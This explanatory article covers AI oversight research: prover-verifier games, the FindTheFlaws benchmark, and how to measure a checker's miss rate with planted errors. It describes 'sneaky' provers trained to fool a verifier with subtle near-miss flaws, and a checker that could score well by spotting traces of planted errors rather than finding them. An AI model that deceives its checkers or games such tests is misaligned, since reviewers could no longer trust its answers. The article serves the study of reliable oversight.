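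Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, people could judge them as well as they could judge the starting model's solutions. The final solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*, and Recchia and colleagues describe it as modest.

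Whether a more readable model is worth using despite its lower accuracy depends on how many errors get past the reviewer. Suppose one model is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers miss half of its errors, leaving 2.5 undetected errors in every 100 answers. A more readable model that is wrong 8 percent of the time leaves 2 if reviewers miss a quarter of its errors.

In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, their flaws were small and local, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. Rewarding a model for fooling a checker that keeps improving can therefore push the model towards near misses.

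Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating stayed very low. A checker that averages its ratings would therefore be more likely to accept the later solutions, while one that uses the lowest rating could still reject them. People with limited time also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

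The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs known answers during training, so it can help with problems nobody can check only if the clear writing learned on checkable problems carries over to them.

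A newer proposal, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divides the work between two models. Developers first train one to solve problems as accurately as possible, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. This could avoid the legibility tax, but it adds another step where an error could enter. A clear and correct rewrite could also hide a flaw in the original solution.

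### Finding the actual flaw

A judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, and most tests still count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws, a group of five datasets, to test whether judges identify the actual flaw. It contains long solutions to problems in subjects such as medicine, maths, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. Some of the flaws are models' own mistakes, and experts or models instructed to do so inserted the others.

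The researchers asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where. Another model compared these models' explanations with the experts' notes. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the actual flaw in four kinds of material.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
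| Sentences in answers about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The low human score on the medical exam questions comes from a single clinician, while the surgery score is the majority view of three.

The last row is the most relevant to near misses, because the conclusion is right and only the reasoning is wrong. Even the best model found the real flaw in only 40.1 percent of these arguments. But experts also disagreed a lot about them, so some of the recorded flaws may be matters of opinion. The published table also misprints the uncertainty range for the 40.1 percent figure as 74.1 to 86.7 percent, which doesn't contain the figure and matches the range for the medical questions.

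Giving a checker the correct solution to compare with the flawed one seems to help. On the science questions, the best model without the correct solution identified the first error 69.1 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3, given both solutions, identified it 78.5 percent of the time. On the maths questions, the figures were 87.4 and 90.5 percent. The maths difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The science difference is larger, although the two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

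FindTheFlaws doesn't sort errors by how far they are from the truth, and many of them make the final answer wrong. It can show whether a checker finds real flaws, but not how small a flaw must be for the checker to miss it.

### Planting errors at several distances

An organisation can measure this for its own checker with a simpler version of the distance experiment proposed earlier. It would plant errors of fixed sizes, such as doses raised by 10 percent, by 50 percent or tenfold, among claims that experts have confirmed. It should then report the checker's catch rate for each error size alongside its false-alarm rate.

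A single overall catch rate could be misleading. Suppose that 54 of 60 planted doses are ten times too high and the other six are 50 percent too high, such as 45 mg instead of 30 mg. A checker that catches all 54 large errors and three of the small ones has an overall catch rate of 95 percent, but it catches only 50 percent of the small errors.

The number of errors at each distance determines how much the test can show. If a checker misses a share *p* of the errors at one distance, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

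*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 errors, this gives 4.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer.

| Errors planted at one distance, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each bound applies only to the distance tested. A checker that catches 60 tenfold overdoses could still miss most doses that are 50 percent too high. If the tester spreads the 60 errors over six distances, there are only ten at each, and a checker that catches all ten could still miss a quarter of the errors at that distance. Missing one of 60 errors at a single distance raises the bound from 4.9 to 7.7 percent. A tester using five distances needs about 90 errors at each, with no misses, to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 5 percent at all five.

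The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and representative. Sixty changes to the same leaflet would reveal much less than one change to each of 60 leaflets.

Most claims in the test should be unaltered, because most claims in a real pipeline are true. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so a test in which half the claims are false could overstate how well a reviewer catches errors in ordinary work. If only one claim in 100 is false, a test with 60 planted errors needs 6,000 claims. A hospital could spread these over months of ordinary work, as long as a program tracked the planted errors and removed any the reviewer missed before they reached a patient.

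### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard for the checker to catch as the errors its pipeline actually produces. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to catch. But a reviewer had already noticed every natural bug in their comparison, so unnoticed natural bugs might be just as hard to catch as the inserted ones.

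Planting errors can also leave traces that reveal which items have been altered. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better. A tester could run a similar test before using planted errors, since a checker that recognises the traces could score well without finding the errors.

A model could also write the errors, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest for their sneaky prover. Such errors might look more like a model's ordinary mistakes than a contractor's would. But the sneaky prover learned to fool a particular verifier, so its errors could be much harder to catch than a model's accidental mistakes. Recchia and colleagues have the opposite concern about their own datasets, whose flaws may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its judge.

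Planted errors can't show how many natural errors get through. To estimate that, experts would have to compare a random sample of the claims that the checker accepted with their sources. If they found no errors in 300 claims, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the accepted claims were wrong. If they found errors, they could measure how far each was from the truth and plant more errors of similar size in the next test.

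Such an audit takes a lot of experts' time because they have to do by hand the checking the system was supposed to save them. It is also impossible for work that no expert can fully check, where planted errors may be the best evidence available.
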